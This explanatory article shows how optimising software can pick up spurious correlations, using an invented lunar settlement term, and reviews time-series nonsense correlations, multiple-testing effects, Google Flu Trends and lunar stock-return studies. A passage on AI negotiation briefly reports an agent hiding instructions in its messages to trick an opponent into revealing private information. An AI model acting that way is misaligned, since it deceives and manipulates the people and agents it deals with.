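# Spurious correlations in decisions optimised by AI: how a system could propose a settlement term tied to the moon

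## How an optimising system arrives at a settlement term

A spurious correlation is a statistical association between two quantities that does not come from one affecting the other. Software that learns from past cases and then searches for the best decision can rely on such an association, because neither step requires a causal link. For example, when a creditor and a debtor agree on a sum to be paid in instalments, the software might recommend making each instalment due at a new moon because debtors with such dates happened to pay more in the past.

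The firm and figures that follow are invented, and there is no known report of a real system proposing a lunar payment schedule. The process is ordinary, though. The system starts with records of past settlements, uses a model to predict the outcome of a new one, searches over possible terms, and makes a proposal.

### The claims firm and its records

Suppose a claims firm has 400 debt settlements from the last six months, and its database holds 10,000 features for each. A feature is a recorded variable, such as the size of the debt, the debtor's postcode or the number of instalments, that a model may use to predict an outcome. Software derives most of these features from a few dozen raw entries, and dates produce especially many. From one due date, it can calculate the weekday, the week number, the number of days to the next public holiday and, if somebody has attached an astronomical calendar,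 the number of days to the nearest new moon. The database can therefore include a lunar feature even if nobody at the firm has considered the moon.

The firm also records the outcome of each settlement as the share of the agreed sum that the debtor paid. If a debtor agreed to pay £2,000 and paid £1,500, the outcome is 0.75.

The records contain new-moon instalments even though nobody chose the dates to match the moon. A lunar month, the time from one new moon to the next, lasts 29.53 days on average, and a calendar month about 30.4. A monthly schedule that starts at a new moon therefore drifts from it by only about a day each month. Three consecutive monthly instalments due on the 14th stay within roughly three days of the same point in the lunar cycle. Ordinary agreements can therefore be grouped into "new moon" and "full moon" ones simply because of when their payments start.

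### From the records to a proposal

Two quantities correlate when they tend to move together. The usual measure, the correlation coefficient, runs from −1 (one falls in a straight line as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (both rise together in a straight line). Among the 400 settlements in the firm's records, debtors whose instalments fell close to a new moon paid a somewhat larger share. This pattern may not hold for the next settlement, because chance, a third factor or the way the firm gathered its cases could each have produced it.

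The firm then fits a predictive model, which is a function that estimates the outcome of a new case from the pattern of past ones. Write *x* for the facts of a case that the firm cannot change, *t* for the terms of the settlement and *y* for the share paid. Fitting means adjusting a function *f* until its estimates lie close to the recorded outcomes, commonly by making the sum of squared errors as small as possible:

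Σ (*y*ᵢ − *f*(*x*ᵢ, *t*ᵢ))²

Nothing in that expression refers to causes, so a column that helps to shrink the sum gains weight in *f* whether it holds the debtor's income or the phase of the moon. The firm has 25 columns for every settlement, so many columns might help.

A careful firm would fit the model to only some of the 400 cases, perhaps 300, and keep the rest as held-out data, used only to check the model. If the estimates are about as good on the held-out cases as on the others, the model has probably picked up more than the quirks of individual files. The held-out cases still come from the same six months and the same firm, which limits what the check can catch.

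Next comes the search. The objective is the quantity that the firm has set the system to make as large as possible, here the money recovered from settlements. The optimiser is the procedure that searches possible decisions for the one with the highest estimated value. This one compares 200 candidate terms: a lump sum within 30 days, six payments on the first of the month, weekly payments on Fridays and so on. For a debtor who has agreed to pay a sum *S*, it picks

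*t*\* = the candidate *t* with the largest *S* × *f*(*x*, *t*)

On an agreed sum of £2,000, an estimated share of 0.70 for payments on the first of the month yields £1,400, and an estimated 0.76 for payments at the new moon yields £1,520. If no other candidate yields more, the system selects payment at the new moon.

A person writing out 200 payment terms by hand would be unlikely to include one tied to the moon. But software can also generate candidate terms by taking every column that describes a term and trying different values in it. If one of those columns is "days from due date to nearest new moon", the software can set it to zero, which produces a candidate term with payment due on the new moon. This design choice matters a great deal, and it is easy to overlook because the people who set up the search may think they have specified only payment dates.

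Finally, the system shows a manager at the firm a single line proposing instalments due on the date of each new moon, with an expected recovery of £1,520. The predicted extra £120 is probably too high even if the moon mattered, because choosing the highest of 200 estimates favours overestimates.

### A column of numbers and a word

A numerical optimiser processes the moon as a column of values between 0 and about 15. If the column were renamed "c7214", the optimiser would produce the same term with the same estimate, to the penny. It cannot flag the clause as strange, because that requires knowledge about moons and wages that is not in the table. A collections manager would immediately ask why a debtor's bank balance should follow the lunar cycle.

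A language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants, has by contrast learned from enormous amounts of text, including text about moons, paydays and contracts. If asked to review the clause, it can point out that most wages arrive on calendar dates. It could also write a fluent justification for the clause if prompted to, so its knowledge is a safeguard only when somebody uses it to check the clause.

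Understanding what words mean does not ensure sound terms either. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had language models bargain over several attributes at once. The models worked out early and accurately what the other side wanted, but did not reliably use this to get better deals for themselves. The final agreements followed the opening offers more closely than the values each side was told to pursue. When the experimenters required the models to spell out what they wanted in return for each concession, individual turns looked more strategic, but the agreements were no more efficient. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a cruder failure, in which an agent agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone when the buyer had hoped to spend $500. These bad terms came from the influence of opening offers in the first case and a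 disregarded budget in the second, not from a spurious pattern in past data.

Researchers have begun to put the two kinds of system into the same market. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) describes a tournament of rule-based, search, optimisation and learned negotiators, with an extension that adds nine language models from the Llama and Qwen families and a DeepSeek-R1 distillation. Each language model played 40 negotiation-days in each role, alongside three rivals of the older types. The same software checks limited which offers every negotiator could legally make and the direction in which those offers could move. One reason to build such checks is that they leave little room for an eccentric clause from either kind of negotiator.

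### What AI does in settlement and bargaining now

Real systems mostly decide much less than a payment schedule. In *Robot mediator settles first ever court case*, Legal Futures described what it believed to be the first court case of its kind, a dispute over about £2,000 in fees that a trainer claimed from a client after a personal counselling course. Telephone mediation had failed and the court had fixed a hearing date. The two sides then tried Smartsettle ONE, a Canadian online tool, and agreed on a sum of money in under an hour. Each party moves two flags along a slider, a green one that the other side sees and a yellow one that is in effect a blind bid. Algorithms learn the parties' bidding tactics and priorities and nudge them towards agreement without revealing the hidden bids.

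Other products predict what a court would do. The Toronto company Blue J Legal, for instance, trained algorithms on tax law and precedent to assess likely legal outcomes. Gans (2024), in *Demand for Artificial Intelligence in Settlement Negotiations*, asks who would pay for such a prediction. In his model a plaintiff wins a judgment *J* with probability *p*, and plaintiff and defendant face trial costs *c*P and *c*D. Settling saves both sets of costs, and if the parties share that saving equally the defendant pays

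*t* = *pJ* + ½(*c*D − *c*P)

Suppose a plaintiff has a 60% chance of winning a £10,000 judgment, and a trial would cost the plaintiff £500 and the defendant £2,500. The settlement is £7,000. A perfect forecast that the plaintiff will win would raise it to £11,000, more than the judgment itself, because the defendant is also paying to avoid the cost of a trial. A perfect forecast that the plaintiff will lose would reduce it to zero.

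Gans finds that if both sides hold the same beliefs, neither buys the forecast, because they do better to settle first and save the fee. Demand appears when their beliefs differ. Suppose the plaintiff puts the chance of winning at 60% and the defendant puts it at 20%. Their valuations of the case are then £4,000 apart, more than the £3,000 they would jointly save by avoiding trial, so without a forecast they go to court. If a forecast is on sale, one party buys it and they settle. This result is theoretical, and Gans assumes a perfect forecast to simplify the algebra. The AI in the model predicts who would win at trial but does not decide how or when the defendant pays, which limits the model's relevance to the lunar example.

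Language models now handle whole negotiations, usually over prices. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the company gave 69 employees $100 each and had its Claude models buy and sell their belongings in an office marketplace for a week. Claude interviewed each person beforehand, then made deals without anyone approving them individually. In the run that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The terms were unremarkable, with a median price of $12 across all four parallel runs. The stronger model, Opus 4.5, sold a broken folding bike for $65, while the weaker Haiku 4.5 sold the same bike for $38.

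One agent bought 19 ping-pong balls as a present for itself because the employee had told it to get itself a gift for under $5. Another bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had, because it had learned his tastes from a short interview but not what he owned. Strange outcomes can therefore come from instructions or missing information rather than a statistical fluke, and anyone investigating a strange term should check both before blaming the data.

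The sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), narrowed the choice to books. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish news article, adds that 201 employees took part and that Anthropic told half the agents to be ruthless. That instruction gained them 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, a sixth of the gain from moving from Haiku to Opus.

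Larger samples require simulation. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), a Yale-led study, reports 15,000 negotiations between five models that newer ones have since overtaken. Every model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 product listings. Each side had a private limit, the most it would pay or the least it would accept, and in 200 of the listings no price satisfied both limits. OpenAI's o3 did best. As a seller, it opened at about three times its minimum and then lowered its price, which won it 77% of the available gain on average while still closing 95.6% of the deals worth making. When o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5% of the cases where it should have walked away.

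The agents in that study could attach a side offer to a price, and their instructions encouraged them to explore bonuses and bundles, but they were scored only on the price. This matters for the comparison with the claims firm, because a system that isn't rewarded for unusual side terms has no incentive to search for them.

Newer models reach agreement even more readily. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) paired GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max with one another in supply-chain bargaining, and all 1,440 negotiations ended in agreement. That is a little worrying if one party proposes a nonsensical clause, though the experiment did not test this.

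Companies including Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use such agents for supplier deals at scale, according to GlobeNewswire's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), a press release about a competition that MIT researchers organised. Entrants from more than 40 countries designed agents that took part in over 180,000 negotiations, some over contracts with several issues. Warm agents did better than cold ones. The unfamiliar behaviour in the competition was in the agents' tactics. Realtid mentions an agent that hid instructions in its messages to try to trick its opponent into revealing private information.

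The product closest to the example is probably Smartsettle Infinity, a sister product of the small-claims tool. It lets the parties add conditions to a settlement, and Legal Futures gives the examples of paying by instalments, withdrawing a bad review and continuing to buy from the other side. The mediator Graham Ross, who worked on it, noted that someone who pays over 12 months is likely to pay more in total. Software already exists, then, that handles instalment terms, and other software predicts legal outcomes from past cases. But the parties supply the conditions in Infinity, while the claims firm uses a search to generate them and scores each one with a model of what past debtors paid. None of the systems described here does both.

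## What makes a correlation spurious

If the moon does not affect payment, something else must explain why new moons coincided with fuller payment in the claims firm's records. The usual explanations are chance, a confounder, the way cases were selected, and trends or cycles over time. More than one can apply to the same records.

### Where such patterns come from

Chance produces some correlation in any finite sample. Among 400 settlements, a few unusually reliable debtors may happen to have had due dates near a new moon, and if a system searches 10,000 features, some will match the outcome by luck. Bell and Wang (2026) plot one such correlation, between the moon's phase and air quality, in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*. It comes from sampling error, and a new sample corrects it.

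A confounder is a third factor that affects both of two correlated quantities, or is correlated with one and affects the other. Suppose one client sent the firm a batch of debtors with steady salaries, and their agreements happened to begin at a new moon. These debtors pay more because of their salaries, so the new-moon dates predict payment without affecting it. More cases from the same client would only strengthen the pattern, which could still fail abruptly when a different client's debtors arrive.

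*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) demonstrates that kind of failure with simulated data. The outcome depends on two hidden factors, *U* and *Z*, through the formula *Y* = 2*U* + *Z* plus noise. One visible feature follows *U*, and another follows *Z* in the first environment and −*Z* in the second, so the second feature's correlation with the outcome changes sign. A model fitted to both features in the first environment did well there, but its squared error was about 18 times as large in the second, however much data it was trained on. The causal predictor had about the same error in both environments.

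Patterns can also come from the way cases reach the database. Suppose a branch office forwards only the settlements that debtors paid in full, and that the branch's due dates fell near new moons. The combined records would link new moons to full payment, but including the branch's unpaid settlements would have removed the link. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey from TU Darmstadt, gives the example of a collection in which every waterbird picture carries a photographer's signature and no landbird picture does, so a model can sort the birds by signature. The survey calls such correlations sampling-induced and contrasts them with world-induced ones, such as the tendency of waterbirds to appear in front of water, which would persist in a perfectly representative collection.

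Two quantities in the firm's records can also correlate simply because both rise over time. If household finances improved steadily over the firm's six months, the share paid would rise along with the case numbers, which are assigned in order, but renumbering the files would not recover any more money.

*Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (Yule, 1926) gives a classic example. Between 1866 and 1911, the Church of England's share of all marriages and the death rate both fell, and their yearly figures had a correlation of 0.95. By the usual formula, the odds against such a value arising by chance were many millions to one. Yule also rejected the explanation that the progress of science had caused both declines. He thought the correlation was a fluke that would disappear in a much longer record.

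He argued that the formula had failed because it treats each observation as independent of the one before, whereas this year's death rate is usually close to last year's. To show how misleading this can be, he took two identical waves, one running a quarter of a cycle behind the other. Their correlation over a whole cycle is zero. Over a short stretch, each wave is nearly a straight line, so the correlation is usually close to 1 or −1, and values near the true figure of zero are the least common. In another example, the true correlation was 0.5, but about one in eight samples covering a fifth of the cycle gave a correlation below −0.8.

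Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, found the same problem in series with no regular cycle. They simulated independent random walks, in which each value equals the previous one plus a random step. With 50 points in each series, a standard test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time gave one in 76% of the simulations. When they tried to explain one random walk with five unrelated ones, the false alarm rate was 96%. Using the changes from one point to the next instead of the levels brought it down to between 2% and 10%. They also cite a regression for British consumption from 1947 to 1962 that explained 99% of the variation in levels and none of the variation in changes.

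The problem is fairly easy to treat once somebody notices it. McCallum, in *Is the Spurious Regression Problem Spurious?*, argues that a conscientious researcher would notice, because successive errors of the fitted model are so clearly correlated. In his simulations, correcting for this correlation brought the rate of false findings close to its proper level. His argument is a fair defence of careful econometricians, but it is less reassuring about software that scores thousands of columns without anyone checking the errors for each one.

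Collecting more data doesn't necessarily help. Ernst, Shepp and Wyner proved in *Yule's "Nonsense Correlation" Solved!* that the correlation between the continuous versions of two independent random walks has a standard deviation of nearly 0.5. In simulated walks of 10,000 steps, the middle 95% of correlations ran from −0.83 to 0.83.

Calendar effects can arise in a similar way. Bariviera, Plastino and Judge (2018), in *Spurious seasonality detection*, simulated daily returns with no weekly cause and divided them into five-day weeks. In purely random noise, their main test found weekday patterns in 50 of 1,000 simulations, matching the 5% error rate they had set. Patterns were more common in series with long memory, where high values tend to follow high values over long stretches. At one setting, 309 of 1,000 simulations had an abnormal number of weeks with the lowest return on Monday and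 the highest on Friday. A firm that searches its due dates could find a weekday or lunar effect for the same reason, if its payments merely drift up and down over time.

### What researchers mean by "spurious"

Statisticians usually call a correlation "spurious" when neither quantity affects the other, as in all these cases, though their usage varies. Ernst and colleagues, for instance, use the word only for correlations that a third series produces, and call correlations between independent random walks "volatile".

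Machine-learning researchers use "spurious" more loosely. Bell and Wang classified 287 papers on the subject and found only 12 that treated spuriousness in causal terms. Most judged a correlation by what happens when a model uses it, and Bell and Wang call these ways of judging "pragmatic frames". Among the 287 papers, 126 objected that the correlation fails on new data, 104 that it is irrelevant to the task, 80 that using it could cause harm, and 53 that a person doing the same task would not use it. Some papers raised more than one objection.

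A correlation can be spurious in several senses at once. Bell and Wang discuss a model that Zech and colleagues (2018) trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. The model learned to recognise a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Technicians at different hospitals put the token in slightly different places, so its position helped to predict how common pneumonia was at each hospital. The token has nothing to do with the lungs, and a doctor would ignore it. Its position might not help to predict pneumonia at a fourth hospital, and a wrong diagnosis could hurt a patient.

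In other cases, the objections to using a correlation conflict. Online abuse often targets minority groups, so a mention of such a group is a true and stable predictor of abusive text. But a filter that relies on it will also remove harmless posts by and about members of those groups. Similarly, a developer who wants a system to outperform human experts can't consistently reject every pattern that experts would not use. In a settlement, doing so would rule out an unusual payment date that works along with one that doesn't.

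Whether a correlation counts as relevant or stable also depends on people's choices. No pattern holds under all conditions, so researchers have to decide which conditions count, and Bell and Wang found that they rarely state which ones they chose. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* treats the water behind a bird as spurious if the task is to classify the bird by its body, but as relevant if the task is to classify it by habitat, in which case the body is spurious.

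Recent papers still use "spurious" in different ways. *Probing the Probes* (2025), which examines methods for locating human concepts inside neural networks, defines a spurious feature as one that predicts the concept but is not causally necessary for it. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) also starts with non-causal features, but within a paragraph it turns to poor accuracy for particular subgroups and to models that use race or gender as a cue. Readers of a technical report therefore have to check which problem the word refers to.

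The strength of a correlation does not determine whether it is spurious. *FiLoRA* (2026) found that in RAVDESS, a set of recordings of actors expressing emotions, superficial visual features carried about as much information about the labels as the actors' expressions did. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* allows that even a perfect correlation can be spurious.

The causal sense is the most useful for the claims firm. The firm intends to choose the due dates, so it needs to know what about a date makes debtors pay.

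### A stable correlation without a causal link

A non-causal correlation can still be useful for prediction, and Bell and Wang give another lunar example. The tidal range, the difference between high and low water, varies with the moon's phase, and so does the brightness of the night. The two therefore correlate, although holding back the sea with a barrier would not darken the sky. Somebody who knew only the peak brightness of each night could still predict changes in the tides reasonably well.

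This correlation lasts because the moon drives both quantities, and the physics behind each link does not change from year to year. The claims firm's correlation might not last. Wages affect whether debtors can pay, but nothing keeps payday aligned with the new moon, so the two can coincide for months and then fall on different dates.

### How a payday effect comes to look lunar

Suppose that debtors pay most reliably just after payday, at the end of the calendar month, and that the moon has no effect at all. Suppose also that new moons happened to fall at payday in the middle of the firm's six months of records. Because the lunar month is slightly shorter than the calendar month, which averages 30.44 days, the two cycles separate and then realign after

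1 ÷ (1/29.53 − 1/30.44) ≈ 990 days

The correlation between them over a shorter period follows from some trigonometry. Count the days *t* from a day on which payday and new moon coincide. Let the reliability of payment follow cos(2π*t*/30.44), a wave that peaks at every payday, and let closeness to the new moon follow cos(2π*t*/29.53), which peaks at every new moon. Assume that instalments fall due evenly across all days. Calling the two angles *a* and *b*, the product of the waves is

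cos *a* × cos *b* = ½ cos(*a* − *b*) + ½ cos(*a* + *b*)

The part with *a* + *b* repeats about every 15 days, so over several months it averages out to almost nothing. The part with *a* − *b* takes 990 days to repeat and does not average out. Each original wave has a mean of about zero and a variance of about ½, so dividing the average product by ½ gives the correlation. What remains is the average of cos(2π*t*/990). For a window of *T* days centred on the coincidence, that is

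*r* ≈ (1/*T*) ∫ cos(2π*t*/990) d*t*, from −*T*/2 to *T*/2

= sin(π*T*/990) ÷ (π*T*/990)

For a window centred *u* days from the coincidence, the correlation is this value multiplied by cos(2π*u*/990), which lies between −1 and 1. The strongest possible correlation, positive or negative, in *T* days of records is therefore |sin(π*T*/990) ÷ (π*T*/990)|, which is about 0.95 for 180 days and 0.79 for a year.

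The figure of 0.95 is the correlation between the two underlying patterns. Individual debtors miss payments for many reasons, so the correlation between the moon and actual payments would be much weaker. A real payday effect is also probably a sharp spike rather than a smooth wave, which would weaken the correlation further without changing when it peaks or reverses. Even so, six months of data, including the held-out cases, would give the firm very little basis for distinguishing a payday effect from a new moon effect.

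This is a version of Yule's problem. His two waves had the same period, and a short window covered only a fraction of it. The firm's records cover less than a fifth of the 990-day cycle that determines how paydays and new moons line up. The problem is less obvious here because the records include about six of each, which looks like plenty.

At first, the lunar term would work, because it would put payments just after payday. The advantage would be gone by about 248 days after the middle of the records, a quarter of the way through the long cycle. After about 495 days the pattern would be reversed, with new moons falling midway between paydays and payments due at the worst time.

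This would affect the firm sooner than those figures suggest, because the midpoint of its records is already 90 days past when the records end. A debtor who starts at that end date and pays at the next twelve new moons makes the first five payments in the better half of the pay cycle and the other seven in the worse half. Dates picked at random would do slightly better overall.

A different cycle would drift at a different speed. Suppose the firm bills its debtors every 28 days and they pay most reliably just after a bill arrives. The lunar month is longer than the billing cycle, so each new moon now comes about a day and a half later relative to the bill. The cycles realign after

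1 ÷ (1/28 − 1/29.53) ≈ 540 days

and the pattern reverses after about 270. Putting 540 in place of 990 in the formula gives the strongest lunar correlation that records of a given length could contain:

| Length of records | Monthly payday | 28-day billing |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| 365 days | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| 540 days | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| 990 days | 0.00 | 0.09 |

Longer records help here, unlike with random walks, because the effects of regular cycles cancel out by the time the cycles realign. But the firm has only six months of settlements, and it would need about two years and nine months of them for the payday effect to cancel out completely.

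## Chance patterns in large searches, and the case of the moon and stock returns

A payday effect has a real cause, even if it appears in the software's results as a lunar effect. Chance can produce a lunar pattern with no cause, and searching through more features will turn up stronger chance patterns. Their expected strength is fairly easy to calculate for the claims firm, which has 10,000 features and 400 settlements.

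### The strongest of 10,000 unrelated features

Even if no feature in the database has anything to do with payment, each one will by chance have some correlation with the share paid. These correlations form a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of cases. For 400 cases, that is 0.05. The usual 5% test counts a correlation as significant if it is more than 1.96 standard deviations from zero, which here means stronger than 0.098. An unrelated feature has a 1 in 20 chance of passing, so about 500 of the 10,000 features will pass.

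The strongest of them will go well beyond 0.098. The chance that one unrelated feature lands more than *c* standard deviations from zero, in either direction, is at most 2 × exp(−*c*²/2). Among *p* features, the expected number beyond that point is at most 2*p* × exp(−*c*²/2). Setting this equal to 1 gives the distance that about one feature might reach, *c* = √(2 ln 2*p*). Dividing by √*n* turns the distance back into a correlation:

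largest |*r*| ≈ √(2 ln(2*p*) ÷ *n*)

For the firm, this is √(19.8 ÷ 400), or about 0.22, more than twice the threshold for a single test. The shortcut in the derivation makes this slightly too high, and a more exact calculation gives about 0.20. That would still impress an analyst who saw only the winning feature, because a single unrelated feature has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching 0.20. Reporting the winner on that basis is data snooping, which means trying many patterns on the same data and reporting the one that fits, without allowing for the number tried.

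The same formula gives these values for searches of other sizes:

| Features searched | 100 cases | 400 cases | 1,600 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.13 |

The number of features has a small effect on the firm's figure, because it enters the formula through a logarithm. A hundred times as many features would raise the figure only from 0.22 to 0.27. The number of cases matters more, and four times as many would halve the figure.

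The formula assumes that the features are independent of one another and that the cases are too, but neither is true of the firm's records. Many of its 10,000 features come from the same due date, so they amount to fewer independent features. Even if they amounted to only 1,000, the largest chance correlation would still be about 0.19. Dependence between cases is more serious because it raises the largest chance correlation. If debtors arrive in batches from the same client, 400 settlements might carry only as much information as 100 independent ones, and the largest chance correlation would then be about 0.45.

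The relevant probability is that some column would do this well by chance, which is close to certain with 10,000 columns. The lunar column in particular was unlikely to rank first, but some column had to, and most have no obvious connection with payment. A manager would find it just as striking if the week number or the last digit of the postcode ranked first.

### Fifty million search queries

Google ran a far larger search when it built Google Flu Trends, a service that estimated flu levels from what people typed into its search engine. Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, started with 50 million of the most common queries in the United States. They tested each query separately against the weekly percentage of doctor's visits that were for flu-like illness, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reported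 for nine regions. This meant fitting 450 million models, though each region had only 128 weeks of data, or 1,152 data points in all nine.

They did take precautions. They ranked each query by its average correlation across the nine regions, because an unrelated query is much less likely to match nine regions than one. They also chose not to remove irrelevant queries beforehand, because finding queries unrelated to flu at the top of the list would have shown that the method was faulty.

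The final model used the top 45 queries because that number gave the best predictions on data held back from fitting. All 45 concerned flu, its symptoms and remedies, or related illnesses. But 19 of the next 55 were unrelated to flu, including "high school basketball" and "oscar nominations", both of which Americans search for in winter, during flu season. Accuracy dropped steeply when "oscar nominations", the 81st query, was added.

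The formula above would not have predicted this, because for 50 million features and 1,152 independent points it gives a largest chance correlation of 0.18, while the final model had an average correlation of 0.90 with the data used to fit it. But the points were far from independent. Flu levels this week are usually close to last week's, the regions rise and fall together, and the 128 weeks came from only four winters. A query can match four winters quite well by being popular in the cold months. Basketball therefore matched more because of its season than by fluke, and in such a large search, some query like it was likely to rank highly.

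Testing on held-out data did little to rule out a seasonal match. The average correlation was 0.97 on 42 later weeks that Ginsberg and colleagues had kept out of every earlier step. But those weeks covered one more ordinary flu season, so a query that merely tracked the winter would also have done well.

The service then made two large errors. According to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*, it failed to detect the first wave of the H1N1 pandemic in 2009, and in the 2012–13 season it overestimated flu considerably and put the peak three weeks late. The first wave arrived in spring, when a model that had partly learned to recognise winter would be expected to do poorly. The 2012–13 overestimate may instead have come from healthy people who searched for flu because they were worried, a risk the original team had warned about.

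The search found queries that held useful information about flu, mixed with patterns that happened to coincide with it. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, compared the errors in Google's estimates with those in the CDC's preliminary figures, which are all that officials have in real time. Google's average squared error was about 33 times as large in the 2012–13 season and about 2.5 times as large across the other seasons. But when they adjusted Google's estimates using recent CDC figures, the error fell by 44% overall and was lower than that of the preliminary figures. The claims firm's model would probably contain a similar mixture, with the size of the debt and the phase of the moon both contributing to the same estimate.

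### How much history a trading strategy needs

Investors face the same problem when they compare trading strategies by backtesting, which means applying each strategy to past prices to see what it would have earned. They usually score a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of the returns. A worthless strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but its measured annual ratio over *y* years varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√*y*. An analyst who tries enough worthless strategies will therefore find one that looks good.

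Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, worked out how many years of data an analyst needs to guard against this. Suppose the analyst tries *N* independent strategies, all worthless, and does not want the best of them to be expected to reach a Sharpe ratio of *S*. The minimum backtest length, in years, is

*y* ≈ [(1 − γ) Z⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + γ Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(*N*e))]² ÷ *S*²

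Here γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Z⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The expression in square brackets is the expected value of the largest of *N* random draws from that curve. For 45 strategies it is about 2.24, and its square is about 5. Somebody who tries 45 worthless strategies on five years of prices should therefore expect the best one to show a Sharpe ratio of 1, which many investors would consider good. Seven strategies are enough to expect the same result with two years of prices, and 10,000 are enough with about 15 years.

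As in the firm's case, the required amount of data grows with the logarithm of the number of attempts. An outsider needs that number to apply the formula, but Bailey and colleagues note that analysts rarely report it. They also show that if past price movements influence later ones, an overfitted strategy can be expected to lose money on new data instead of breaking even.

### The first lunar studies

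Anyone with a list of past prices can test them against the moon's phases, which are available for centuries back. A Society of Actuaries newsletter (2002) described two University of Michigan working papers that had done so. The first, by Ilia Dichev and Troy Janes, appeared in 2003 as *Lunar Cycle Effects in Stock Returns*. It reported that returns in the 15 days around a new moon were about double those in the 15 days around a full moon. This was true of all the major American indexes over 100 years, and of nearly all the major indexes in 24 other countries over 30 years.

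The individual results are weaker than this suggests. According to a blog post by the investment firm Hull Tactical, the Dow Jones Industrial Average returned 0.035% a day in the seven days around a new moon and 0.017% a day around a full moon between 1896 and 1999. Daily returns vary so much that this gap had a t-statistic of only 0.96. A t-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and it has to reach about 2 to pass a 5% test. If the true gap were as large as the measured one, it would take around 450 years of prices to reach 2. The S&P 500 also gave 0.96 from 1928 to 2000, but it covers much of the same market and period.

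The case therefore rests mainly on the other countries. Pooling all 24 gave daily returns of 0.055% around new moons and 0.023% around full moons, with a t-statistic of 3.43. But stock markets tend to rise and fall on the same days, so 24 countries provide much less than 24 times the evidence of one, and treating them as independent would overstate the result.

Yuan, Zheng and Zhu addressed this problem in the second Michigan paper, *Are Investors Moonstruck?* (2006), which covered 48 countries from January 1973 to July 2001. They combined the countries into global portfolios and, in a separate analysis, adjusted the standard errors for the way markets move together. Returns were lower around full moons by 0.26 to 0.40 percentage points per lunar month, or between 3% and 5% a year, depending on the portfolio and the number of days counted. They estimated that trading on the pattern would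 cost about 1.2% a year, which would leave some profit.

In the country-level analysis, the lunar phase accounted for only 0.1% to 0.5% of the variation in returns (*R*²), equivalent to a correlation of about 0.03 to 0.07. Such a small effect could still be profitable if it were reliable, because an investor could repeat the trade every month.

Yuan and colleagues knew the result might be spurious, and they ruled out many other explanations. The gap remained when they left out the days of major economic announcements, and when they allowed for higher returns in January or before holidays and for a difference between the first and second halves of the calendar month. Their 28 years of data cover the 990-day cycle of new moons and paydays more than ten times, so a payday pattern would be hard to mistake for a lunar one.

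Other parts of the paper are less convincing. For the G7 countries, whose markets are the largest and best studied, the gap was not statistically significant. In the portfolio that weighted countries by market value, it lost significance when the researchers excluded five major shocks, including the 1987 crash and the Asian financial crisis. For all 48 countries together, the main estimate had a t-statistic of 2.25. About 1 in 40 unrelated patterns would produce one at least that large, in either direction, by chance. An estimate that allowed each country its own average return had a t-statistic of 3.54, which is much less likely to arise by chance. Neither figure accounts for the unknown number of patterns that other researchers had already tested on the same prices.

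### Why shifting the cycle adds little evidence

One check by Yuan and colleagues is weaker than it looks. They tested whether any monthly cycle would produce the same result by shifting the start of the cycle by 1 to 29 days and repeating the analysis for each shift. Returns inside the window were still lower after a shift of a few days, but higher after a shift of about half a cycle. In between, the difference was close to zero. They concluded that only cycles that closely track the moon could produce the effect.

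These are not 29 separate tests. Each one compares a 15-day window with the other 15 days of a 30-day cycle. If the window moves by one day, 14 of its 15 days stay the same. If it moves by 15 days, the two halves simply swap places, and the estimate has to change sign. More generally, for a shift of *k* days, up to 15, the correlation between the original window and the shifted one is

1 − 2*k*/15

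The correlation between the original window and the shifted one is 0.87 for a shift of one day, close to zero for seven or eight, and −1 for fifteen. If the original result was a fluke, caused by a few bad days that happened to fall near full moons, shifting the window would still produce a smooth wave, with low returns at small shifts and high returns at large ones. A real lunar effect would produce the same wave, so the check can't distinguish between them.

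Changing the length of the cycle would have been a more informative test. In 28 years, a 20-day cycle repeats about 520 times and a 40-day cycle about 260 times. Two cycles are almost unrelated if one completes at least one more turn than the other over the whole record. So there are about 260 distinct cycle lengths between 20 and 40 days, and about 13 of them would pass a 5% test by chance. If the lunar cycle of 29.53 days had matched returns clearly better than the other 259 or so, the lunar effect would have been much harder to dismiss.

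### What later studies found

In *Are investors moonstruck?*, Keef and Khaled (2011) studied 62 stock indexes from 1988 to 2008. After allowing for the previous day's return, Mondays and the turn of the month, they found higher returns around new moons but no overall effect of the full moon.

This only partly supports the earlier work. The first 13 years of Keef and Khaled's data overlap with the period that Yuan and colleagues studied, so much of the evidence is the same. The details also differ, since Yuan and colleagues found the largest gap in emerging markets, whereas Keef and Khaled's new-moon effect did not depend on a country's income per person.

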